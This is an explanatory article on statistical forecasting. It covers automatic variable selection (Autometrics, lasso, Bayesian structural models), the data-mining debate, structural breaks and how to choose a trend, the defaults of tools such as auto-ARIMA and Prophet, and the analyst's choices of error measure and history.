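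This may be the wrong choice for a forecaster, because the previous quarter's inflation is already known when the forecast is made, while current inflation would itself have to be forecast. The tie-breaking rule ignores this. Kock and Teräsvirta (2011), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables using Neural Network Models*, describe Autometrics as "partly a black box", though one whose settings the user can change.

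### What the significance level costs

The most important setting is the significance level, the chance that the test keeps a variable that has no effect. These are the survival rates for a single test in a large sample:

| Expected t-ratio | 1% test | 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (irrelevant) | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 28% | 52% |
| 3 | 66% | 85% |
| 4 | 92% | 98% |

If all 40 of the planner's candidates were irrelevant, a 1% test would keep 0.4 of them on average and have a 33% chance of keeping at least one. A 5% test would keep 2 on average and have an 87% chance of keeping at least one. But the stricter test drops more of the variables that matter. If four variables each had an expected t-ratio of 3 and the tests were independent, the 1% test would keep all four 19% of the time, compared with 52% for the 5% test.

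Only more information lowers both error rates at once. The expected t-ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, so raising it from 2 to 3 takes 2.25 times as much data, for example 135 months instead of 60.

Selection also exaggerates the effects it keeps, because a weak variable survives only when its estimate happens to be high. If the true effect of advertising is 20 units and the standard error is 10, the estimate must exceed about 26 in absolute value to pass the 1% test, and the estimates that pass average about 32. Autometrics can correct for this, reducing an estimate of 32 to about 25. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2010), in *Evaluating Automatic Model Selection*, found that the correction roughly halved the squared error of the coefficients on irrelevant variables that had survived, but made little difference for relevant ones.

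### Outliers and shifts as candidates

A strike or a lost customer can distort every coefficient in the model. Autometrics can deal with this by creating an indicator variable for each month, equal to 1 in that month and 0 in all others, and testing which indicators are significant. Sixty months give sixty indicators, too many to include at once. In the simplest version, the program adds the first thirty, records the significant ones, removes all thirty and does the same with the other thirty. It then tests all the recorded indicators together. At the 1% significance level, it would keep 0.6 indicators by chance on average.

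The more obvious approach, fitting a model and then removing the months with the largest errors, can miss a location shift (a sudden change in the average level) because the shift inflates the typical error and no single month stands out. The supplement by Doornik and Hendry includes a simulation in which the last 20 of 100 observations were 3 standard deviations higher than the rest. With a 1% test, the indicators picked out 55% of the shifted observations and 0.4% of the others. With a shift of 4 standard deviations, they picked out 86% of the shifted observations. Step indicators, which equal 1 up to a given date and 0 afterwards, detect lasting shifts more reliably.

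The indicators also offset a side effect of the diagnostic tests. When errors have occasional extreme values, the tests often fail, and the program keeps irrelevant variables because deleting them would make a test fail. In one simulation at the 1% significance level, the diagnostic tests raised the share of irrelevant variables kept from 1.2% to 8.1%. Using indicators instead of the tests lowered it to 1.5%.

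With 40 variables and 60 indicators, the planner would have 100 candidates but only 60 observations, so Autometrics could not fit the general model and would search the candidates in blocks instead. Doornik and Hendry acknowledge that adding or dropping an irrelevant candidate can change the blocks and therefore the final model.

### How often the search finds the right model

Researchers can test these programs on artificial data, where they know which variables belong in the model. Hoover and Perez (1999), in *Data mining reconsidered*, wrote a program that imitated part of the LSE procedure and ran it on nine known models, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. They based the experiment on a 1983 study by Michael Lovell, who had found that searching for the best fit did not select useful models.

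Doornik and Hendry later compared the 1999 program with Autometrics on four of these models. The candidates were four past values of the outcome and the current and previous values of 18 US macroeconomic variables, which again makes 40. There were 139 quarters of data. These are the results at the 1% level:

| What drives the outcome | Irrelevant kept: 1999 program | Irrelevant kept: Autometrics | Exact model found: 1999 program | Exact model found: Autometrics |
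|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own past | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 68.6% |
| Its past and variable A | 3.0% | 1.5% | 24.6% | 69.6% |
| Its past and variable B | 0.9% | 1.5% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| Its past, A and B | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Autometrics was more consistent than the older program, though the older program did better on the third model. Both almost always failed on the last model because the two terms for variable B had average t-ratios of only −0.7 and 0.5, too weak for any test to detect reliably. The significance level mattered as much as the program. At 5%, Autometrics found the exact model in only 16–18% of runs for the first three cases.

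Hoover and Perez considered their results broadly supportive of the LSE approach for stable data with fairly simple dynamics. Hansen (1999), in *Discussion of 'Data Mining Reconsidered'*, replied that simple information criteria worked at least as well as Hoover and Perez's complicated algorithm. The two approaches are more similar than they look, since every information criterion implies a significance level. With 139 observations, the BIC adds a variable when its t-ratio exceeds about 2.2, which is equivalent to testing at roughly the 2.6% level.

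Castle and colleagues tested a harder case, with 2,000 observations and 1,000 candidate variables. Ten of the variables were relevant, with expected t-ratios from 2 to 6.5. A 1% test kept 1.01% of the irrelevant variables and 81% of the relevant ones, almost exactly as theory predicts. The average model contained about eight relevant variables and ten irrelevant ones. With a 0.1% test, it contained about seven relevant variables and one irrelevant one. A long list of candidates therefore needs a much stricter test than the conventional 5%, at least when the aim is to identify the right variables.

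The same study separated two sources of error. The cost of inference is the error from testing variables even when the starting model is exactly right. The cost of search is the additional error from starting with too many candidates. In simulations with 100 observations and up to 147 candidates, search usually added less error than inference when there were many weak relevant variables. It added more when there were a few strong ones. This supports the case for automation, since a person who started with the right list would still have lost many of the weak variables.

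The broadest comparison is by Castle, Qin and Reed (2011), in *Using Model Selection Algorithms to Obtain Reliable Coefficient Estimates*. They ran 21 selection methods through 360 experiments with 1,000 simulated datasets each. They varied the number of candidates (5, 10 or 15), the number that were relevant, the strength of the effects and the sample size, and ranked the methods from 1 to 21 by the accuracy of the coefficients. No method won everywhere:

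| Method | Average rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autometrics, 5% test | 9.4 | 3.7 | 17.6 |
| Autometrics, 1% test | 9.9 | 1.1 | 21.0 |
| Adding variables one at a time, 1% test | 10.6 | 2.3 | 21.0 |
| BIC | 10.6 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| AIC | 11.6 | 3.1 | 19.0 |
| Keeping every variable | 12.7 | 1.0 | 20.9 |

Keeping every variable was the worst method on average but the best when every candidate was relevant. With ten candidates, 75 observations and expected t-ratios of 2, the BIC beat the AIC when up to four candidates were relevant and lost to it when more were. Autometrics had its clearest lead when at most half the candidates were relevant and their effects were weak. In 54 of those 58 experiments, Autometrics with a 1% significance level did at least as well as every method outside the Autometrics family.

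These simulations favour selection because the relevant variables were always on the candidate list, the relationships never changed, and the candidates in the 21-method comparison were unrelated to one another. Accurate coefficients also don't guarantee accurate forecasts. Most of the evidence for Autometrics comes from its developers and their co-authors.

### Lasso and spike-and-slab priors

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the sequence of tests with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It minimises

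Σ(yₜ − Σβₖxₖₜ)² + λΣ|βₖ|

where the βₖ are the coefficients on the candidates xₖ and a larger λ means a heavier penalty. When the candidates are unrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and drops those that reach it. Coefficients of 20, 8 and −3 with a reduction of 5 become 15, 3 and 0. The software usually chooses λ by testing the model on held-back parts of the data. The lasso is fast, and it can handle more candidates than observations, but it often keeps many irrelevant variables. On the artificial data with ten highly correlated relevant variables, Doornik and Hendry found that it kept all ten, plus eight of the ten irrelevant ones. With 1,071 candidates it kept 167 irrelevant variables. That matters less for forecasting than for explanation, because many of the extra coefficients may be small. In the Hoover–Perez experiment in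 which the outcome depended only on its own past, a lasso that chose λ by the BIC found the exact model in 53% of runs, against 28% for Autometrics at the 5% level.

Bayesian structural time series models, which Steven Scott and Hal Varian developed at Google, combine a trend and a seasonal pattern with explanatory variables. They choose the variables with a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is the probability, set before seeing the data, that a coefficient is exactly zero. The slab is a wide distribution of plausible values if it is not. The software draws thousands of models in proportion to their probability given the prior and the data, and averages their forecasts. If the planner expects 3 of the 40 candidates to matter, each has a prior probability of 7.5%. With 60 observations, unrelated candidates and a slab that carries as much information as one observation, a t-ratio of 2 leaves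 the probability at about 7%, a t-ratio of 3 raises it to 46%, and a t-ratio of 4 raises it to 96%. A variable with a t-ratio of 3 would appear in just under half of the sampled models, so the forecast does not depend on a single yes-or-no decision. The planner's guess of 3 affects how easily variables are included, much as the significance level does in Autometrics.

### What the analyst still supplies

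All of these methods choose from a list that somebody has to write. If a competitor's price is missing from the list, the software can only find partial substitutes for it. Listing everything is not a solution either, because the list grows too long. Doornik and Hendry calculate that the squares, cubes and cross-products of 40 variables add 12,300 candidates. They avoid most of these by converting the variables into uncorrelated combinations and adding three transformations of each combination. Even so, Castle and colleagues conclude that prior analyses of which variables matter and how quickly they act "remain invaluable".

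The analyst also sets the significance level. One rule is to use no more than 1 divided by the number of candidate variables, which keeps about one irrelevant variable on average. For 40 candidates, that is 2.5%. Another rule, from Hendry, is based on the sample size and gives about 4% for 60 observations. Neither rule depends on what a forecast error costs the firm.

Finally, the analyst can force variables into the model. An analyst who believes from theory or experience that price matters can keep it whatever its t-ratio and let the software choose among the rest. By first removing the part of each other candidate that is correlated with price, the software can ensure that the estimated price effect is the same whether or not any of them are kept. In one of the large simulations by Doornik and Hendry, forcing in the ten correct variables cut the search time from 12.5 to 6.5 minutes. When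 they forced in five correct and five irrelevant variables, the search still found the other five correct ones, and the five irrelevant ones were not significant at the 5% level.

### The dispute over data mining

Economists have long used "data mining" as an insult for trying many models and reporting the one that looks best. *Three attitudes towards data mining* (Hoover and Perez, 2000) distinguishes economists who want to avoid the practice, those who trust only results that hold up across many specifications, and those who, like Hoover and Perez, think intelligent mining is essential.

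One argument against automatic selection is that it can pick irrelevant variables by chance. With 40 irrelevant candidates, at least one will appear significant at the 5% level 87% of the time, and a reader who sees only the final model cannot tell that 40 were tried. Selection also invalidates the usual standard errors, which assume that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. The statisticians Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher showed that the distortion can be serious in samples of realistic size, especially for variables near the significance threshold. Castle and colleagues accept that selection does not work well for such variables.

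Defenders reply that the objection applies to bad searches, and that an automatic search at least has known error rates. Campos and Ericsson (2000) list four pejorative senses of data mining and argue that the Hoover–Perez approach answers each. They applied a similar algorithm to consumer spending in Venezuela and obtained an economically sensible model from relatively few observations. Pagan and Veall, in *Data mining and the econometrics industry*, regard data mining as a necessary part of econometrics. They accept that researchers may report selectively, but expect competitors to check any important finding. Spanos (2000) points to a double standard among theorists, who often blame data mining for evidence against their theories but readily present evidence for them.

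Clive Granger, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on time series, questioned Hendry about using PcGets as a research tool, and Hendry answered, in *A Dialogue Concerning a New Instrument for Econometric Modeling* (Granger and Hendry, 2005). In *Comments on the 20th Anniversary Issue of Econometric Theory*, Granger (2005) wrote that the aim was to explore the limits of such a tool. He did not reject automatic selection, but preferred to run several good methods, compare their results and possibly combine them.

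The simulations largely show that automatic searches need not produce mostly spurious results, provided the test is strict enough for the number of candidate variables. They don't resolve the objection about standard errors in general, and the error rates hold only if the model's assumptions do. Forecasters can avoid part of the dispute because they can check a forecast against new data whether or not the model contains the "true" variables. Forecasts often fail that check for reasons unrelated to the search.

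### Why a well-selected model can forecast badly

If the future values of an explanatory variable are unknown, they have to be forecast first, and any error in those forecasts carries into the sales forecast. A variable such as consumer confidence can therefore have a high t-ratio and still be useless for forecasting sales.

The more serious problem is that relationships change. *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, Ericsson's (2016) interview with Hendry, includes an example from Hendry's own work. Late in 1967, Hendry forecast British consumer spending for the first half of 1968. The Chancellor then threatened to raise sales tax unless people spent less. People rushed to buy before the increase, and spending fell when the tax went up. Hendry's model took no account of the threat or the reaction to it, and its forecasts failed badly.

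In the 1980s, Treasury models that Hendry had helped to inspire failed more systematically. They assumed that spending returns to a long-run relationship with income. A 1986 law made borrowing easier, which shifted that relationship upwards, but the models kept forecasting a return to the old one.

The same thing can happen to the planner. Suppose a model assumes that sales close half the gap to a normal level of 500 each month, and a new retail contract raises the normal level to 600. Once sales settle at 600, the model forecasts 550 every month, 50 units too low, until somebody refits it. The naive forecast would be right on average as soon as the data included one month at the new level. In the late 1990s, Hendry was surprised to realise that a naive model could beat even the process that had generated the past data.

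One remedy, called intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Here the latest error is 50, so the corrected forecast is 600. Like differencing, intercept correction adapts quickly to a new level but makes forecasts less accurate when nothing has shifted. Forecasters call such methods robust devices.

In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) tested variable selection in simulations where the behaviour of the explanatory variables changed abruptly. In one case, forecasts made before the change had a mean squared error of 54.4 when they used only the outcome's own past, and 54.5 when they used selected explanatory variables that also had to be forecast. With the variables' true future values, which no forecaster has, the error would have been 16.4.

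Selecting variables became useful once the change had appeared in the data. The forecast error was 50.4 with only the outcome's own past and 18.3 with selected variables forecast from their own histories. It fell to 11.2 when the forecaster assumed that each variable would keep its latest value.

When nothing changed, the naive forecast of the outcome itself had a squared error 12–21% higher than that of a model of the outcome's own past. Just after a change, its squared error was 34–42% lower than the model's on average. Card, a method that the same researchers developed for forecasting competitions, did somewhat better than the naive forecast just after a change. Later on, the advantage over the model largely disappeared.

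### How strict the test should be for forecasting

When there are no structural breaks, a variable is worth keeping in a forecasting model if its expected t-ratio exceeds 1. Castle and colleagues find that this rule still holds when there are breaks, and conclude that forecasters should use looser tests than the conventional 1% or 5%. They tried significance levels from 0.1% to 32%. Testing at 32% means keeping any variable whose estimated t-ratio exceeds 1 in absolute value.

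But the estimated t-ratio can differ from the expected one, and a test at the 32% level would keep about 13 of 40 irrelevant variables. Whether a loose test improves forecasts therefore depends on the candidate list. The table shows how much larger the squared forecast error is than it would be if the true coefficients were known. It assumes 60 months of data, 40 candidates that are unrelated to each other and have known future values, and expected t-ratios of 2 for the relevant ones.

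| Relevant candidates | 1% test | 5% test | 32% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 33% | 37% | 57% |
| 15 of 40 | 87% | 73% | 64% |

The strict test works best when the analyst's list of candidate variables is speculative, and the loose test works best when the list is well chosen. The same pattern appeared in the comparison of 21 methods.

Location shifts complicate the choice further. If the relevant variables shift unpredictably after the forecast date, the shift causes most of the forecast error and the significance level hardly matters. If irrelevant variables shift, a loose test can make the forecast much worse, because any that the model keeps will move a forecast that should not have changed. In one such simulation by Castle and colleagues, the squared error just after the shift was 1.2 for a model that used only the outcome's own past, 2.6 with selected variables and 5.4 with every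 candidate included.

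## Should the forecast include a trend, and can the software decide?

A trend is an explanatory variable whose future values do not need to be forecast, because future dates are known. But past growth may not continue, and the forecast error from misjudging growth increases with every step of the horizon.

### Four kinds of trend

The word "trend" covers four models that behave quite differently:

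- A fixed straight line. Sales vary around a line that never moves, so after an unusually good month the forecast returns to the line.
- Drift. Sales grow by a constant average amount per month from wherever they are now, so a good month raises every later forecast.
- A changing local trend. The growth rate itself moves with the data, as in the updating equation for g in exponential smoothing.
- A damped trend. The growth rate again moves with the data, but the forecast multiplies it by a factor φ below 1 at each step. Over h steps, total growth is φ + φ² + … + φʰ times the current rate.

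*Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of an online textbook, uses the same equation for the fixed line and the drift, yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + nₜ. The deviations nₜ are stable with a fixed line, but with drift they have a unit root and can move away from the line permanently.

The table compares the four for a product with a current level of 500, growth of 5 units a month and a typical one-month error of 10. It leaves out seasonality and errors in the estimated parameters. The local and damped trends use α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and the damped trend uses φ = 0.9.

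| Trend | Forecast, 12 months | Forecast, 36 months | Typical error, 12 months | Typical error, 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 560 | 680 | 10 | 10 |
| Drift | 560 | 680 | 35 | 60 |
| Local | 560 | 680 | 39 | 149 |
| Damped | 532 | 544 | 32 | 71 |

Three of the models give the same forecasts but very different prediction intervals. The fixed line implies that sales three years ahead are as predictable as next month's, which few planners would believe. A local trend allows growth to change repeatedly, so its intervals become very wide further ahead. A firm that sets safety stock from the prediction interval therefore needs to know whether the software has fitted a trend and, if so, which kind.

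### When a drift is worth estimating

For drift, the mathematics is simple enough to show exactly when a trend helps. Suppose a series grows by c per step on average, with independent shocks of standard deviation σ:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + c + eₜ

The value h steps ahead is the last value plus h·c plus the sum of h shocks. The shocks add hσ² to the expected squared error of any forecast. The naive forecast also misses the growth h·c, so its expected squared error is

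hσ² + h²c²

A forecaster who includes drift has to estimate c, usually as the average of the T past changes. That average has a variance of σ²/T, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in it by h. The expected squared error is then

hσ² + h²σ²/T

Drift therefore lowers the expected error when c² is greater than σ²/T, or

|c|√T / σ > 1

The left-hand side is the expected t-ratio of the drift, so the threshold of 1 is the same as for any other explanatory variable. The horizon cancels out, so it does not affect whether including drift helps, but it does affect how much the errors differ. With 48 past changes, σ = 10 and a true drift of 3 units a month, the expected squared error one month ahead is 109 without drift and 102 with it. Twelve months ahead, it is 2,496 without drift and 1,500 with it.

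With a true drift of 1 unit a month, the twelve-month errors are 1,344 without drift and 1,500 with it. Although the product is growing, the forecaster does better to ignore the growth because 48 changes are too few to measure it precisely. With that many changes, including drift reduces the error only if the true drift is more than 1.44 units a month. A drift of 1 would be worth estimating only with more than 100 past changes.

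The software cannot apply this rule directly, because it has only the estimated t-ratio, which varies around the expected one with a standard deviation of about 1. Adding a drift improves the fit part of the AIC by about t² and raises the penalty by 2, so the AIC includes the drift when the estimated t² is above about 2. This corresponds to the threshold of 1 for the expected t-ratio, because the estimated t² is on average the square of the expected t-ratio plus 1. The BIC includes the drift only when t² exceeds ln T, which is 3.9 here, a stricter threshold than forecasting accuracy alone would justify.

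These are the twelve-month results for each rule, treating σ as known:

| Rule | Drift included, c = 3 | Squared error, c = 3 | Drift included, c = 1 | Squared error, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never include drift | 0% | 2,496 | 0% | 1,344 |
| Always include drift | 100% | 1,500 | 100% | 1,500 |
| AIC | 75% | 1,689 | 25% | 1,477 |
| BIC | 54% | 1,941 | 11% | 1,437 |

Leaving out a drift of 3 instead of estimating it raises the expected squared forecast error by 996, while estimating a drift of 1 instead of leaving it out raises the error by only 156. The increase from estimating can never exceed h²σ²/T, which is 300 here, but the increase from leaving the drift out has no limit. This is a reason to use a loose test like the AIC, provided that the drift c stays the same in the future.

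The estimated drift also depends only on the first and last values, because the average of the past changes equals the difference between them divided by T. If a one-off order adds 48 units to the final month, the estimated drift rises by 1 and the forecast's starting point by 48, so the forecast for twelve months ahead is 60 units too high.

### US electricity, 2003 to 2013

Growth rates change in real data. Hyndman and Khandakar used an annual US electricity series from 1949 to 2003 and published forecasts up to 2013. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the annual total fell from 4,157 billion kilowatt-hours in 2007 (*Monthly Energy Review*, 2017) to 4,066 billion in 2013 (*Electric Power Annual 2013*, 2015).

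| Forecast from data to 2003 (billion kWh) | 2007 | 2013 | 95% interval for 2013 | Error in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 3,848 | 3,848 | – | −218 |
| Automatic ETS, current version | 4,057 | 4,371 | 3,012–5,730 | +305 |
| Automatic ETS, 2008 version | 4,087 | 4,410 | 3,759–5,096 | +344 |
| Automatic ARIMA with drift | 4,112 | 4,529 | 4,172–4,887 | +463 |
| Actual | 4,157 | 4,066 | | |

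The automatic exponential smoothing model has a local trend. It gives the latest change a weight of about 22% in its estimate of growth, and so projects the recent rate of 52 billion a year. The ARIMA model has a drift of 66 billion a year, close to the average growth over the whole history. The drift has a standard error of 7.6 billion and a t-ratio of 8.8, which is large enough to include it under any of the criteria.

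For four years the drift looked like a good choice. In 2007 the ARIMA forecast was 45 billion kilowatt-hours too low, the closest of the four, while the naive forecast was 309 billion too low. Then growth stopped. Generation fell to 3,950 billion in 2009 and was still just 4,079 billion in 2016. By 2013 all the trend forecasts were too high, and the naive forecast had the smallest error. The misses were slightly worse than the table shows, because EIA later put generation in 2003 at 3,883 billion, about 35 billion above the figure the models started from.

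The ARIMA interval excludes the outcome, 4,066. Its width reflects only future shocks and leaves out uncertainty about the drift, for which one standard error amounts to 76 billion over ten years. Including that uncertainty would widen the interval to about 4,142–4,916, which still excludes the outcome. The ARIMA model assumes that growth continues at its long-run average. The local trend model allows growth to change, and its interval contains the outcome but is too wide to be of much use for planning a power station.

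The example shows that a high t-ratio is evidence about past growth, and that no selection rule using data to 2003 could have detected that growth would stop after 2007. However, one series cannot show which model is better in general.

### How the tools settle the question by default

Much software decides about the trend indirectly. In the R package's automatic ARIMA function, the differencing tests limit what the information criterion can choose. As the source code, Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R*, shows, the options depend on the total number of ordinary and seasonal differences:

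| Total differences | Constant | Long-run forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average level, if it improves the score | Returns to a fixed level |
| 1 | Drift, if it improves the score | Grows by a constant average amount, or doesn't grow |
| 2 | None | Continues the growth in recent data |

The criterion therefore decides about the trend only in the middle row. Suppose the software takes both a seasonal and an ordinary difference of the planner's monthly sales and adds no other terms. If the latest month was 60 units above the same month a year earlier, every forecast month will also be 60 units above the same month a year earlier. The forecast has a trend even though the output contains no drift term, and the software never compares this model with one that has no trend.

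Adding a constant to a model that differences the data twice would create a quadratic trend, which R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* (2012) calls "particularly dangerous when forecasting". A constant of 0.1 units would add about 8 units to the forecast after twelve months and 67 after thirty-six.

Users can switch drift off, but it is on by default in the R version, according to R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*. In Nixtla's Python version, it was off by default until version 2.0.0. The release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms list the new default as a breaking change, meaning one that can alter the results of existing programs. A firm using the old default would have had no drift in any of its ARIMA forecasts unless somebody had changed the setting. For a product with c = 3 in the example above, the squared error is 2,496 without drift and about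 1,700 with it.

The automatic exponential smoothing function tests for a trend directly, using the AICc. However, none of its models can return to a fixed average. Hyndman and Khandakar say the philosophy behind exponential smoothing is that the world is non-stationary.

Prophet, an open-source forecasting program from Facebook, assumes there is a trend and estimates where it bends, fitting a line made of straight segments. According to Prophet's *Trend Changepoints*, the program begins with many dates at which growth might change and penalises the size of each change, as the lasso penalises coefficients. Most of the changes therefore end up close to zero. The penalty applies to changes in growth, so it does not test whether there is any growth. The forecast extends the last segment.

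Packt's *Regularizing changepoints*, part of a book on Prophet, explains that Prophet by default considers 25 possible bends, all in the first 80% of the history. The 80% limit stops Prophet from treating the last few noisy observations as a new trend, but it also delays the response to a real one. For the planner's sixty months, no bend can occur in the last year. For the electricity series, a user with data up to 2013 would have 65 annual observations, and the last possible bend would be in 2000. Prophet could not place a bend in 2007 until the data reached about 2022, unless the user changed the setting.

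Products built on Prophet inherit its assumption that a series has a trend. According to *Forecast model configuration*, in the documentation for the monitoring service Grafana, the default trend mode is called "Auto" and assumes some trend, so users who don't want one have to turn it off.

Bayesian structural models leave the choice of trend to the analyst. In Scott's R package bsts, the user builds the model by adding components, such as a level that varies over time without a trend, or a level with a local trend. The software estimates how fast the level and growth rate change. It uses a spike-and-slab prior to select explanatory variables, but this prior cannot remove a trend the user has added.

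### Damping and the Theta method

Choosing between no trend and a full trend is risky when the evidence is weak, and two popular methods avoid the choice by producing forecasts between the two.

The parameter φ determines how quickly a damped trend flattens. If the planner's product is growing by 5 units a month, φ = 0.9 limits total future growth to 45 units, while φ = 0.98 allows 245. The software estimates φ from one-step errors, which contain little information about growth several years ahead. For US bond yields, the automatic procedure chose a φ of 0.80, so the forecast could rise or fall by only about four times the latest monthly change. The 2008 model for electricity, an annual series with percentage growth, had a φ of 0.965. This lowered the 2013 forecast from about 4,540 to 4,410 billion, far too little to matter.

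The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos published in 2000, fixes the amount of compromise in advance. After removing any seasonal pattern, it works as follows:

1. Fit a straight line to the whole history.
2. Subtract half of the line from the data.
3. Forecast what remains by exponential smoothing without a trend, which gives a flat forecast.
4. Add back half of the line, extended into the future.

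The Theta forecast rises at half the slope of the fitted line. With a smoothed level of 500 and a fitted slope of 5 units a month, the twelve-month forecast is 530, close to the damped trend's 532. Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that Theta is a special case of exponential smoothing with drift, as Hyndman and Khandakar note.

The earlier derivation helps to explain why halving works. Using half the estimated drift gives an expected squared error of

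hσ² + h²(c² + σ²/T)/4

For the product with a true drift of 3, using half the estimated drift gives an expected squared error of 1,599, slightly worse than the 1,500 for the full drift but far better than the 2,496 for none. With a true drift of 1, the error is 1,311, lower than with either the full drift or none. Half the drift beats both alternatives whenever the expected t-ratio lies between about 0.6 and 1.7, the range where a test is most likely to make the wrong choice. It also limits the error if growth stops. For the electricity series, half of the ARIMA drift gives a forecast of about 4,180 billion for 2013, which is 113 billion too high, but its forecast for 2007 is about 177 billion too low.

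Larger collections of series provide similar evidence. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Forecasting principles from experience with forecasting competitions*, put damping trends and growth rates first in their list of principles. They describe the M4 data as having mostly stable growth rates with occasional large shocks, conditions in which past growth is informative but unreliable. Theta, which damps the trend, had the lowest sMAPE in M3, and their M4 entry also damped its growth estimates. They later devised a simple method that halves the average past change. Its logarithmic version beat Theta on low-frequency series in both M3 and M4, although the outcomes were available to them by then.

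They found the same problem in forecasts of COVID-19 counts. Early in the pandemic, a version of their method that extrapolated the growth in cumulative counts overestimated later counts, so they averaged it with a version that was less sensitive to growth.

This is good evidence for damping as a default across many series, but it doesn't show that damping is right for a particular product. A firm that halves every trend will under-forecast any products that grow quickly for years, and running out of those may cost it the most. The competition data were also anonymous, so nobody could use knowledge of what the series measured.

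### What a person may know that the data cannot show

A person who judges a trend by eye from a chart has the same information as the software. The reason to involve a person is that they may know relevant facts that aren't in the series.

Suppose sales of the planner's product grew by 5 units a month because a retailer was adding it to one more store each month, and it has just reached the last store. The drift has a high t-ratio, and automatic methods will project it forward, but the planner knows its cause has ended. The best forecast for the twelfth month is about 500, not the 560 that the drift implies.

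Saturation is harder to see because growth towards a limit looks much like unlimited growth at first. Suppose two products each start at 20 units a month and follow S-shaped (logistic) growth curves with the same initial growth rate of about 10% a month. One has a ceiling of 500 units a month and the other 1,000. After twelve months they sell 61 and 63 units, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. After forty-eight months they sell 418 and 713. A forecaster cannot estimate the ceiling from the first twelve months of sales, but might be able to from the number of stores or potential customers.

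If a factory can make only 540 units a month, sales cannot reach 560, although demand might. A planner deciding whether to expand the factory should leave this capacity limit out of the demand forecast.

Most tools let the analyst enter this kind of knowledge. The automatic ARIMA function can exclude drift, and Prophet offers flat growth or logistic growth with a ceiling or a floor, as Packt describes. A wrong limit damages the forecasts, which can never cross it. Grafana advises users to choose values that correctly bound the data.

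Outside knowledge does not guarantee a better trend. EIA's *AEO2013 Early Release Overview* (2012) projected that US electricity consumption would grow by 0.9% a year until 2040, taking into account gas prices, support for renewable energy and new environmental rules. That is about 38 billion kilowatt-hours a year, well below the 52 and 66 billion in the two automatic forecasts, though the EIA had nine more years of data. Net generation, a closely related measure, grew by only 0.2% a year from 2012 to 2016. So far the specialists had also expected too much growth, although four years are a small part of a 28-year projection.

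## Which choices does the analyst still make before and around the automatic search?

Before an automatic search starts, the analyst chooses the error measure, the stretch of history, the treatment of unusual months, the seasonal period, the scale of the data and the list of candidate models. The software does not change these choices, so they limit what it can find. For example, a planner who enters a seasonal period of 1 for monthly data will never get a model with a December peak.

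### The error measure

Suppose the kitchenware firm also sells a fish kettle. In 70% of weeks nobody buys one, and in the other 30% the firm sells five. Average demand is 1.5 a week. Two candidate forecasts compare as follows:

| Weekly forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.25 |

The forecast of 0 is wrong by 5 in 30% of weeks, so its average absolute error is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The forecast of 1.5 is wrong by 1.5 in 70% of weeks and by 3.5 in the rest, so its average absolute error is 1.05 + 1.05 = 2.1. Squaring the errors reverses the order because it penalises the error of 5 much more heavily. Software that minimises absolute error will therefore forecast zero fish kettle sales every week, and software that minimises squared error will forecast 1.5.

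The right choice depends on what the firm does with the forecast. If it is buying steel for the next 100 weeks, it needs the expected total of 150 kettles, which squared error gives. If it is restocking the shelf each week, it has to weigh unsold kettles against missed sales. Suppose an unsold kettle costs the firm 1 and a missed sale costs 3. Stocking none then costs 4.5 a week on average, stocking two costs 4.1 and stocking five costs 3.5. Five is the best stock level, but neither error measure leads to it. The planner should ask for the 75% quantile, because the cost of a missed sale is 75% of the two costs combined.

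In *AutoGluon-TimeSeries*, Shchur, Turkmen and colleagues (2023) describe a free Amazon package that lets the user choose the error measure and the quantiles. They advise choosing a measure that suits the application, and the package weights its models to minimise that measure. However, their minimal example, three lines of code, sets only the horizon, so a user who copies it gets the default measure.

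### The history the software sees

The starting date of the data can decide the result. Hoornweg and Franses (2013), in *Some Tools for Robustifying Econometric Analyses*, re-examined Capistrán and Timmermann's study of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which US experts predict economic variables. One method in the study used an information criterion to choose between the experts' plain average and a version corrected for bias. It did particularly well for inflation on data starting in 1981. When Hoornweg and Franses started in 1968 instead, the criterion always chose the plain average for inflation, so the method lost its advantage.

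Old data can still improve an estimate after a change. Suppose a product has sold at a steady level with a typical monthly deviation of 30 units, and the level shifted after month 36 of 60. As an estimate of the new level, the average of the last 24 months has an expected squared error of 900/24 = 37.5. The average of all 60 months has a variance of only 15, but it is biased by 60% of the shift. Its expected squared error is therefore lower only if the shift was smaller than about 8 units. The planner can only estimate the size of the shift, and the standard error of that estimate is also about 8 units, so the threshold is an expected t-ratio of 1, as it was for explanatory variables and for drift.

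With neural networks, the user makes a similar choice by setting how many past values the network sees. Users make this choice even with Chronos-2, a pre-trained model that needs no fitting to new data (*Chronos-2*, 2026).

The planner also has to decide how to treat unusual months. Suppose the latest month includes an unusual order of 300 units from a hotel chain. In the exponential smoothing equations, with α at 0.2 and both β and γ at 0.1, the order raises the level by 60, monthly growth by 6 and the seasonal term for that month by 30. The forecast for the same month next year rises by 60 + (12 × 6) + 30 = 162 units. Replacing the figure with a normal month's sales removes this effect and lowers the estimated uncertainty. With a typical error of 30, the spike alone would raise the estimated standard deviation over sixty months from 30 to about 49. The replacement is right if the hotel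 chain never orders again, but if it will order every year, the planner has deleted a real seasonal effect. Outlier-detection software can find the month, but it can't determine from the sales history whether the hotel chain will order again.

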